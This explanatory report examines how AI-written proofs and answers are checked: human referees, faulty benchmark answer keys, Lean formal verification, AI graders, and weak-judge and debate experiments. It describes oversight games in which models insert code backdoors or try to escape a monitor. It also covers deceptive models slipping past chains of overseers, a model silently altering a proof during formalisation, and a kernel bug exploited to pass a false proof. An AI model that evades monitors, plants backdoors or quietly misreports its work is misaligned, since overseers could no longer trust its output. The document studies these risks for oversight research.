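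Somebody found and reported a serious error in three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) within a day, and those three were withdrawn. This figure is almost no help in estimating how many of the manuscripts are wrong. A single wrong sign led to all three withdrawals, and the more AI-written papers build on each other, the more results one missed mistake can affect.

Refereeing all 722 manuscripts to First Proof's standard would take about 1,100 referee-days, or about 570 if the referees read only one manuscript for each problem. This assumes the same rate as in June, when 30 referees spent two days on 39 solutions, or about 1.5 referee-days per solution. The June solutions were limited to 12 pages, so longer manuscripts could take more time. Chen quotes OpenAI's estimate that each result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. Even if the referees worked for free,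 the few specialists in each field would have to find the time.

### Answer keys that experts wrote

Exams for AI systems also depend on expert checking, because people have to write the answer key and others have to approve it. Humanity's Last Exam, from 2025, has 2,500 questions written by specialists in many fields. Its organisers kept questions that leading models of the time could not answer.

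That rule makes an exam hard, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose experts submit 100 questions, five with a wrong key, and a model correctly answers 80% of the other 95. The organisers would discard those 76 questions and keep 19. They would also keep all five faulty ones, because a model that gave the correct answer would be marked wrong. This filtering alone would raise the share of wrong keys from 5% to 21%.

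FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, audited the exam's chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and published the results as *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. An AI agent searched the literature for evidence about each answer, and human experts evaluated a sample. FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, give or take about four percentage points. One question asked which noble gas made up the smallest share of all matter on Earth in 2002, and the answer key gave oganesson. Laboratories have made only a few atoms of oganesson, each of which decayed almost at once, and chemists predict that it would be a solid at room temperature.

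FutureHouse also pointed to the exam's review process, which did not require reviewers to verify a question's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes. The exam's makers later organised their own expert review of the same subjects and estimated the rate of disagreement with the answer key at about 18%.

The gap between 29% and 18% may come from how the auditors decided. A contradiction in the literature counts against a key even if the contradicting paper is wrong, whereas a panel of experts can overlook an obscure paper that settles the matter. *HLE-Verified* (2026), in which experts and models re-examined the whole exam, applied a stricter standard and certified only about a quarter of the questions as they stood. It certified nearly half only after revising them and left the rest as uncertain. Some of the questions that needed revision had faulty wording rather than a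 wrong answer.

GPQA included a check of its answer key. Experts who disagreed with the key could read the question writer's explanation and say whether they themselves had made a mistake. After discounting the mistakes that experts conceded, 26% of expert answers still conflicted with the key. This is not the key's error rate, because those conflicts include ambiguous questions and mistakes that the experts did not recognise, as well as errors in the key. Some experts may also have wrongly conceded a mistake because a faulty explanation convinced them.

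The Diamond subset leaves out most of these disputed questions because it requires two experts to have agreed with the key. It should therefore have fewer wrong answers, but the filter can't remove a mistake that the writer and both experts share, such as an error in a textbook they all learned from.

### Errors that nobody has found

Measuring the false acceptance rate of expert review requires a way to know which answers are wrong without relying on the reviewers. In the *BMJ* trials, the researchers knew because they had planted the errors. First Proof, however, relied on the referees' verdicts to decide which proofs were correct, so any of its 17 passing solutions would still count as a success if all its referees had missed the same error. Extra referees make this less likely but, as with journal reviewers, they help less if they all tend to miss the same errors.

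The overlap between referees' reports gives a rough estimate of how many errors they missed. Suppose one referee finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and eight are the same. The first referee has found eight of the second's 10 errors, or 80%. If the first referee also found 80% of all the errors, there are 15 in total. Together the two found 14, so they missed one. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Researchers could try it on the June batch, because First Proof published its referee reports, and Barkallah and colleagues recorded which referees had raised each of the 24 distinct errors in their 13 flawed solutions. However, the estimate would be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see.

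Giving specialists AI-written proofs with planted errors would measure more directly how often they accept flawed proofs. The planted errors would have to resemble the ones that models make, such as changing "almost everywhere" to "everywhere". Otherwise, the test would overstate how well specialists catch errors.

Serious errors can remain in human mathematicians' proofs after the proofs are public. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers, posted online between 2023 and 2025, whose authors later disclosed a flawed lemma, theorem or proposition. In one case, the authors corrected a lemma after someone pointed out a calculation mistake, and the main results did not change. In another, the error affected the main result, and the authors wrote, "we do not know whether it is true".

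## Proof assistants and AI graders as checkers

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language and rejects the proof if any step fails. A human referee may instead skim a dull passage or accept a "standard argument" on trust. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists theorems whose proofs people have formalized, from the four-colour theorem to Fermat's Last Theorem. OpenAI's formal proofs of 2026 use Lean, the proof assistant that Hales discusses.

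### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a statement as a type, or kind of object, and a proof of that statement as an object of that type. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that a proof can have the type "ρ < 1" just as a number ρ can have the type "real number". A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Checking a proof then means confirming that an object has the type its author claims, which is a mechanical task.

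*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes the stages:

1. A person or a model writes the theorem, followed by a list of commands called tactics. One tactic might simplify an expression, and another might apply a theorem from Mathlib, the library that most Lean work builds on.
2. Lean runs the tactics and assembles a single object, the proof term.
3. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks the proof term against a fixed set of logical rules.

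Only the kernel has to be correct, because it rejects any invalid proof term that badly written tactics or a guessing model produce. The proof term is a certificate in the sense of complexity theory, so the check is equally reliable whether the term's author is honest, careless or trying to cheat. Readers still need to confirm that the proof adds no extra axioms and doesn't use Lean's "sorry" keyword, which marks a gap to fill later.

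### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks the theorem as someone wrote it in Lean, which may differ from the theorem they had in mind. The Collatz conjecture is a famous claim about a simple rule: halve a number if it is even, and triple it and add 1 if it is odd. The conjecture is that this leads to 1 from every positive whole number. From 6, for example, it gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Here is an attempt to state in Lean that the conjecture is false:

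```
def step (n : ℕ) : ℕ := if n % 2 = 0 then n / 2 else 3 * n + 1

theorem collatz_is_false : ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ k : ℕ, step^[k] n = 1
```

The second line states that not every *n* reaches 1 after some number of steps *k*. This is true because Lean's natural numbers (ℕ) include 0, and half of 0 is 0, so the rule never gets from 0 to 1. The proof takes only a few lines, and the kernel would rightly accept it, but the theorem has no bearing on the conjecture.

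People make this mistake in practice. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of discussions among Lean users, someone linked to a supposed 140-line proof of the conjecture. Six minutes later, another user pointed out that its version of the conjecture had to be false because it didn't exclude zero.

Other mismatches are harder to see. *FaithSieve* (2026) notes that an AI translation into Lean may drop an assumption, reverse an implication or replace a claim with a different, provable one. Careful human projects have had similar problems. The Kepler conjecture states that no packing of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space. Its formal proof shows that the density within a ball of radius *r* is at most that limit plus *c*/*r*. One critic noticed that the proof allows a different constant *c* for each packing, whereas the intended statement needs one constant for all packings. Both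 versions give the 74% limit for any single packing, but the intended version is stronger.

Models can help look for such mismatches. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports that a model settled nine of 100 open conjectures with Lean proofs. To check the formal statements, one model translated them back into literal English, under instructions not to correct any errors, and another compared the translations with the originals. The paper also works through several of the counterexamples by hand, so readers can check those without Lean.

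### Twenty megabytes of proof

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) distinguishes three things people may mean when they call a proof verified. Derivational validity means that every step follows, which a proof assistant's kernel can check. Representational fidelity means that the formal statement, with all its definitions, matches the informal question. Judging this requires someone who knows both the subject and the formal language. Epistemic significance means that the result is new and matters, which a research community decides over time.

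They then measured how much of OpenAI's August release of ten mathematical results a person would have to read to judge fidelity. The Lean proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. At 2,500 characters a page, that is about 8,600 pages of proof and 23 pages of statements.

But those 23 pages are hard to read. They contain 218 new definitions in support of 38 theorems. The file on the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, has 40 of these definitions, including its own versions of a Turing machine and of the class NP. Many people have already read Mathlib's definitions, but a reader has to check each new one against its standard meaning from scratch. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, but Barkallah and colleagues note that the formal libraries are far from covering modern research. OpenAI's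 records list the release as "agent-reviewed", so the recorded reviewer was an AI system.

Kallel and El Louadi also argue that no program can certify fidelity. To compare a formal statement with an informal question, the program would need a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to check that version. A person must therefore make a judgment at some point, but that judgment may become easier. For instance, an author can prove in Lean that a new definition gives the expected answers in familiar cases. Trying a few small numbers, including 0, would expose the faulty Collatz statement.

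### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

One of the ten August results led to a public argument, and the machine check did not end it. The result concerns groups, which are sets of symmetries with a rule for combining them. Mathematicians can build a von Neumann algebra, an infinite-dimensional relative of matrix algebra, from a countable group. Different groups often produce the same algebra. In the early 1980s, Alain Connes conjectured that a group with two properties never shares its algebra with a different group. The first property is the infinite conjugacy class (ICC) condition, which says that every element except the identity has infinitely many variants, called conjugates. The second is property (T), a form of rigidity.

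OpenAI's model constructed infinitely many different groups that have both properties and share one algebra. *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) explains why the two groups in the basic pair have the same algebra. The groups differ because only one has elements that return to the identity after exactly four repetitions. Building the algebra loses the information that tells them apart, so both groups produce the same one.

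Within a day, a critique appeared whose author claimed to have traced the whole Lean development and found that the groups fail the ICC condition. A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted it, and others found an apparent error in its group theory. People then questioned the critique's origin, because its text looked machine-written and its stated institution seemed to exist only as a website. Someone else audited its revision history, and some participants asked language models which side was right. Four weeks after the release, Kallel and El Louadi found no public record that a qualified specialist had read the 223-line formal statement and explained what it meant.

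They take no side on the mathematics, but their description of the file is strong evidence against the critique. The formal theorem explicitly includes the standard definition of the ICC condition. If a lemma about that condition did not apply to the groups in question, the kernel should have rejected the proof. The objection can therefore be right only if the kernel wrongly accepted the proof or some more basic definition is wrong.

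Kallel and El Louadi also flag the file's definition of property (T), which considers only representations up to a certain size. This limit looks harmless, because if a countable group lacks property (T), the failure shows up in representations within the limit. A specialist still needs to check how the file defines the algebra and when it treats two algebras as the same.

Outside evidence also supports OpenAI's claim. Zhou, who developed a different counterexample with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, says OpenAI's groups have both properties. If Zhou's own proof is right, the conjecture is false even if OpenAI's groups are not counterexamples. MathWorld, an online reference work, already presents the result as established. So the case is better evidence that public disputes about checked proofs can drag on than that the check failed.

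### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Researchers responded more quickly to a result from October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that any method for solving 3-SAT puzzles with *n* variables must, in the worst case, take time that grows at least as fast as 2^(δ*n*), for some fixed δ above zero. OpenAI released an AI-written refutation on 26 October, with a machine-checked Lean proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model had found its core algorithm on 16 October.

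Running the new algorithm on some puzzles could not have settled the matter, because the hypothesis concerns how running time grows as *n* increases without limit. People understood the result only after a machine had checked it. The simpler proofs also helped because a Lean theorem about running time depends on how its author defined a computer and a step, and those definitions may not match what people mean by the hypothesis. An ordinary mathematical proof that 3-SAT has a faster algorithm refutes the hypothesis as people understand it, whatever the Lean definitions mean.

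The kernel's acceptance of the proof may have encouraged specialists to spend time on it, though the problem was famous enough to attract them anyway. Machine checking had made the proof's validity easy to establish in both cases, so a plausible reason for the difference is the number of potential readers, since every complexity theorist knows 3-SAT but few people know both von Neumann algebras and Lean.

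### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

When a result comes with both a written paper and a Lean proof, checking the Lean proof does not check the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof, which factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean's kernel accepted the new proof even though the original was false.

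Bastounis and colleagues found less obvious differences between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. One estimate in the paper bounds a function's derivatives by using four extra derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean theorem needs five. Another bound in the Lean version includes a quantity missing from the paper's version and has a different proof. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but anyone reusing the paper's estimates should check them separately.

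They also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguity in mathematical text in every case. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that translating an ordinary paper is hopeless.

### Does formal proof only move the problem?

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that formal verification reduces but does not eliminate the difficulty of judging answers beyond human understanding. People still have to understand how the tools behave and check that the inputs are well specified.

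This is right, but moving the problem can make it much smaller. With Lean, a reader who has good reason to trust the kernel has to check only the statement, not the proof. That leaves little to do for a short theorem that uses only library definitions, but much of the expert work remains for the closest vector problem, with its 40 new definitions.

Marro and colleagues suggest that people focus on checking specific alleged errors, much as they do in debate. The same approach suits formal statements. For example, "Try *n* = 0" is a complete objection to the faulty Collatz theorem and is easy to check.

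Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) similarly argues that Lean code is an important signal, but that readers should test AI-written code before relying on it. According to Xena, nobody had yet run those tests systematically on the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. The three manuscripts withdrawn over a sign error had no Lean code.

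### The objection that a proof needs readers

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes reliable through a social process in which people read, criticise and use it. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to OpenAI's October release. They hold that an unreadable machine proof does not function as a proof, and they raise three objections, about definitions, trust in the checker and usefulness.

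DeMillo and Lipton fear that a model could skip the process of arguing over definitions and perfectly prove something trivial or irrelevant. Their example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, in which the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians argued for about a century before they found a definition of a solid that excludes such cases.

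The danger is real, but the example also supports formal checking. If a definition allowed picture frames, the kernel would reject every proof of Euler's formula, and the author would have to find out why. The kernel would not catch a definition so narrow that it left out solids the theorem should cover.

DeMillo and Lipton list what a reader must trust, including the model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. The model's reasoning doesn't belong on that list, because the kernel checks the final proof however the model arrived at it. The other items are fair concerns. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that passed Lean's kernel by exploiting a bug that could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug, according to *Postmortem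 for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

The false proof also passed an outdated version of nanoda, an independently written checker. De Moura found two unrelated bugs, one in the kernel and one in nanoda, whereas DeMillo and Lipton attribute the failure to shared blind spots. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because it had copied that part of the design. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the kernel bug could also get past Comparator, a tool that OpenAI's August release was set up to use for independent checking.

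Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four extra kernels, one of which has a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. This kernel can recheck the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so users can quickly recheck old proofs when someone discovers a bug. The official kernel checked the proof about the new kernel, and that proof also assumes that a version of set theory is consistent. Users therefore still have to take some things on trust, but several programs would now have to accept a false theorem for it to go unnoticed.

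Deliberate cheating may be a greater risk than accidental error. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a bet over whether a false Lean proof will survive both AI and human review within a year. One participant in the bet says that anyone who reviewed Kumar's false proof, including Claude, could see that it cheated.

The objection about usefulness is the hardest to answer. DeMillo and Lipton say that a machine-checked proof shows only whether a result has been verified and gives mathematicians no new ideas. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results checked in Lean but calls doing so basically an appeal to authority. He thinks mathematicians should still study a result until they have convinced themselves.

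A machine check shows only whether an answer is correct. That is most of what some people want, but far too little for anyone who wants to build on the argument or teach it. People can still study the result afterwards, as the simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis show. It is much less certain that they will do so for hundreds of less famous results.

### AI models that grade informal proofs

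Barkallah and colleagues note that formalising research mathematics can take months or years of expert effort, even with AI help. Having another model read and grade the ordinary proof takes less effort, but models that solve problems well may still grade badly. For example, Barkallah's group cites a finding that Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was only 50% accurate at grading Olympiad proofs.

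*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on university mathematics. Five models attempted 272 problems in ten fields, and 48 people with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven models then graded the same proofs. Several were too generous, and their average scores exceeded the experts' by up to 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick.

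Llama 4 Maverick failed 9.8% of the proofs, while the experts failed 32.3%. Even if the experts also failed every proof the model failed, the model passed at least about 70% of the proofs the experts failed (its false acceptance rate).

A lenient grader inflates pass rates most in fields where the proofs are worst. The experts passed all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs about ordinary differential equations but only 27% of its proofs in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct something new. A grader that accepted every good proof and 70% of bad ones would pass 100% of the differential equations proofs and 78% of the combinatorics proofs. These graders date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

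Giving a grader less to read at a time can improve it. Barkallah's group developed pseudo-formalisation, in which a model rewrites a proof as short modules, each stating its assumptions, argument and conclusion in ordinary language. The model then checks each module separately, and a final step filters out reported faults that don't matter. In one Olympiad proof, an early lemma showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later module used this as if it meant that all the set's nonzero members had the same sign, which is a stronger claim. With the assumptions written out next to the argument, the grader caught the error.

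Pseudo-formalisation and ordinary grading both found around 90% of the errors in 200 AI-written competition proofs, but pseudo-formalisation raised fewer false alarms. It also found significantly more of the 109 known errors in the group's 100 flawed research papers than ordinary grading did. The grader in these tests was GPT-5.4 mini, a small model.

Barkallah's group repeated the process up to eight times and rejected a proof if any run found a serious error. That catches more errors but also rejects more sound proofs. If each run wrongly rejected 5% of sound proofs, independently of the others, eight runs would reject 34% of them.

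Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, make that trade-off explicit. They cap the false rejection rate, because correct solutions to hard problems are rare and valuable, and then try to filter out as many wrong solutions as possible before experts see them. One model splits a solution into smaller and smaller parts and suggests possible errors in each. A second model judges whether each suggested error is real and serious. Checking a specific suggested error turned out to be easier than judging a whole solution.

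On research-level problems from First Proof, with the false rejection rate at no more than 5%, polling the model gpt-oss-120b repeatedly filtered out 36% of wrong solutions. The new method filtered out 58%, and 62% after further training of the second model. If one in 20 candidate solutions is correct and the false rejection rate is exactly 5%, experts would have to read about 14 candidates for each correct one with polling, about nine with the new method, and between eight and nine with the trained version.

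Across all its tests, the new method cut the number of wrong solutions that experts had to review by an average of 46%, or 57% with training. These figures may somewhat overstate the benefit, because Nie and colleagues set the rejection threshold using the test results. In practice, someone would have to choose it in advance.

### Errors that graders share with provers

Graders and provers can make the same mistake of accepting a plausible claim without a proof. The three February answers from Google DeepMind that experts rejected had already passed a check by another Gemini model. Nie and colleagues report that their method found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they examined, and that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked these mistakes.

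Graders are also commonly swayed by style. Gonzalez and colleagues found that they sometimes reward persuasive language that lacks sound logic, and cite earlier work in which graders favoured an authoritative style. A model that has learned to write confidently may therefore also grade confident writing too generously.

Extra votes from one model eventually add little, as do extra referees who miss the same errors. As Nie and colleagues added votes, the share of wrong solutions caught levelled off. A different model might catch some of the remaining wrong solutions, unless it learned the same misconception. Shared misconceptions also limit the back-translation test for formal statements. For example, if two models both treat the Collatz conjecture as a claim about positive numbers, both may miss that the Lean version includes 0.

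### Science outside mathematics

A proof assistant can check a scientific argument only once someone has turned it into mathematics. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) cites projects that use the proof assistant Lean for quantum information, mathematical finance and surface-area calculations. For the last of these, chemists may estimate the surface area of a porous material from how much gas sticks to it at different pressures. Lean can confirm that the calculation follows from the formula, but not that the gas behaved as the formula assumes, that the sample was clean or that the pressure gauge was accurate.

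Most claims in chemistry, biology and experimental physics depend on measurements, so a formal proof alone cannot establish them. A researcher could write "this compound blocks that enzyme" in Lean by adding the measurements as assumptions, but Lean's kernel would accept the proof even if the measurements were fabricated. Someone has to make the compound and test it to find out whether it works.

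## Experiments with weaker models as the checker

Most scientific claims still need a human judge, but each study of human judges shows how well they do with one model. Researchers would have to repeat each study with every new model to find out whether people do worse as models improve. Many therefore replace the person with a weaker language model, which lets them vary the gap in ability between the checker and the model it checks, keep the questions the same, and run the test thousands of times.

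### Model scores against human scores

GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, roughly shows the gap these experiments are meant to imitate. In 2023, GPT-4 scored about 39%, slightly above skilled non-experts (34%) and far below domain experts (65%). Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a public ranking based on the 198-question subset, lists GPT-4o (May 2024) at 50%, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) at 92% and Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) at 95.5%. That was still the highest score on 1 September 2026, and Vals AI has stopped testing new models because scores have levelled off near the top.

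The comparison between models and experts isn't exact, because the human scores come from the full set and the rule for choosing the Diamond questions guarantees that experts do well on them. Still, the best models now clearly answer such questions more reliably than the experts did.

Checking a model's answers by comparing them with an expert's own is nearly useless when the expert is much less accurate than the model. Suppose an expert who is right 65% of the time answers each question independently and rejects the model's answer whenever the two differ. The model is right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the expert's. Over 1,000 questions, the expert would reject about 44 of the model's 50 wrong answers but also about 333 of its right ones, so 88% of the rejections would be mistaken.

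The expert may still check in other ways, such as reading the model's derivation or testing its formula in a simple case. A model that answers better than experts doesn't necessarily make mistakes that experts can't see. GPQA is no longer much use for measuring whether experts can see a model's mistakes, because a score of 95.5% leaves only nine wrong answers, and the answer key may be wrong on some of those.

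### Weak judges of strong debaters

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of two-option questions, using about five million model calls. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for the answers, and that model and three weaker ones judged. On some questions, only the debaters could read the article that contained the answer. On others, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was less able, which is closer to the position of someone reading a physics derivation.

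When the experimenters assigned the sides, judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy with a single adviser. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the article was hidden from the judge, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. On text questions with nothing hidden, debate clearly helped only GPT-3.5. It made Gemma 7B less accurate, as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. The difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro could have been due to chance.

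Kenton and colleagues also tested advisers that argue for the answer they would choose themselves. On text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, that answer was right 84% of the time. Judges were about as likely to side with the adviser when it was wrong as when it was right, so their verdicts gave almost no information about whether it was right. For example, a judge that agrees 90% of the time in both cases would be right 77% of the time, seven points less than one that always accepts the adviser's answer.

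When a second debater argued for the other answer, judges accepted far fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones. Their overall accuracy on these questions was no better than with a single adviser, and worse for the weaker judges.

Experiments with newer models have found a clearer gain from debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved a problem and defended its solution. Another copy of that model acted as critic and decided whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The paper compared this with open consultancy, which used the same solution and defence but no critic. The problems were programming tasks and grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, and a program can mark all of them.

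| Strong model | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Effect of adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 points |

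The last column shows the change in macro-F1, which averages separate scores for recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything does badly on it. The small changes in the bottom two rows could be due to chance, and the third gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers used a simpler prompt.

The gap in solving ability doesn't explain these results. It was almost the same for the pair in the third row (8.5 points) as for the gpt-oss pair (8.7 points), but the critic helped in only one of them. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested its objections. In the two pairs that gained nothing, judges did much less checking once they had a critic's opinion, and treated that opinion as evidence. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs.

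Where the critic helped, it reduced the judge's false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 points and left the false rejection rate roughly unchanged. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than from further rounds of argument.

Recchia and colleagues had not found this kind of gain over open consultancy in any published experiment with human judges and a frontier model. However, both kinds of problem suit a critic unusually well. If a program is wrong, the critic can name an input that makes it fail, and the judge can work through that one case. An objection to an approximation in a physics derivation is often much harder to settle.

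Researchers can also weaken a judge on purpose. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one judge had to answer in fewer than 50 words, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. An extra round of debate helped this judge more than the normal one, but the weakened judge's verdicts were much less reliable in the same debate format.

### How success falls as the gap grows

Those experiments compare a handful of pairs. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, instead fitted curves that relate an overseer's success to the abilities of both sides. They had many pairs of models play four games:

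- **Debate:** the overseer judges which of two debaters is right.
- **Backdoor Code:** the opponent changes a working program so that it fails on one chosen input, and the overseer has to notice.
- **Mafia:** five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them.
- **Wargames:** an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens.

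Only the first two games resemble checking an answer. In every game, the opponent tries to deceive the overseer, so the results don't show how well an overseer would catch honest mistakes.

Engels and colleagues measured skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

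Equal ratings give a 50% chance. An overseer 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

Each model also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The researchers plotted skill in each game against this rating. They expected skill to stay flat while models are too weak to play, then rise steadily, and level off once there is no room left to improve. The results for a simple counting game with a known winning strategy roughly fit that shape.

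Whether oversight gets harder as models improve depends largely on whether overseers or their opponents gain more from general ability. In Debate, better models made better judges but did not win more often as debaters, presumably because each debater faces an opponent. Overseers also gained more than their opponents in Mafia and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, the opponents gained more because stronger models more often produced working backdoors, though those backdoors were no harder to spot.

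To illustrate how the gap matters, suppose both sides gain one point of skill in the game for every point of general ability, and the overseer has a 400-point advantage when the two are equally able.

| General gap | One overseer | Best chain of overseers |
|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 50% | 58% (2 steps) |
| 800 points | 9% | 33% (4 steps) |
| 1,200 points | 1% | 19% (6 steps) |

In a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. If four steps cover an 800-point gap, each model is 200 points more able than its overseer. The overseer's built-in advantage of 400 points still puts it 200 points ahead in the game, so each step succeeds 76% of the time and all four succeed 33% of the time. Without that advantage, adding steps makes success less likely. Across a 400-point gap, one step would succeed 9% of the time and two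 steps 6%.

The calculation treats each step as independent and assumes that a model becomes fully trustworthy once its overseer has won. If one trick fools every overseer in the chain, or a deceptive model gets past its overseer and becomes the next overseer, the probabilities for each step can no longer simply be multiplied.

Engels and colleagues used their fitted lines and the best number of steps to estimate success rates at a general gap of 400 points: 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate rate is only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. Success generally fell further as the gap widened.

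The estimates also go beyond the data, since the models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377 and no two were 400 points apart. The debate results rest on 20 questions from each of four datasets, and on the dataset of yes-or-no questions, neither judges nor debaters improved much with general ability. The slopes, which differ by task, are therefore more informative than the percentages.

It is also unclear whether the gap or the overseer's own skill matters. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models against model judges and found that better judges were fooled less, but had too few pairs of model and judge to tell the two explanations apart.

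### A checker from another family

A checker may not need to be much stronger than the model it checks if the two make different mistakes. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) gave one model's answer to a second model and measured how improbable the answer's wording was according to the second model. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen wrong answer was more improbable than a randomly chosen right one, which would be 50% if the measure were no better than guessing.

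On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam questions that Bowman and colleagues used, the average was 73%, while the first model's own uncertainty gave only 60%. The size of the second model's advantage in strength made no clear difference. One of the best results, 90%, came from Qwen checking OLMo, a model of about the same size from a different family. The advantage did matter on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where checkers with a large advantage averaged 78% and those with a small one 59%. This is probably because a checker can't detect a false fact if it hasn't learned the true one.

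Although the two models are similar in size, Qwen scored 72% on MMLU and OLMo 56%, so the checker in that pair was considerably better at the task. Gorbett and Jana didn't test any checker weaker than the model it checked. Their results suggest that on some tasks a checker need not be much better than the model it checks, but they don't show how well a weaker one would do.

On primary-school arithmetic problems, having the second model solve the problem and compare answers gave 90%, against 62% for measuring surprise. But the strongest checker could solve 90% of those problems itself, and the method loses its value when the checker can't reliably solve the problems, as happens with the expert on GPQA.

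### Mistakes that models share

However, there are signs that different models increasingly make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. It measured how much more often two models gave the same answers than their accuracy alone would produce. This excess was larger among the more accurate models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if they are more accurate.

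Overlap also distorts grading. Goel and colleagues had a large Qwen model mark other models' answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges they tested tended to give higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

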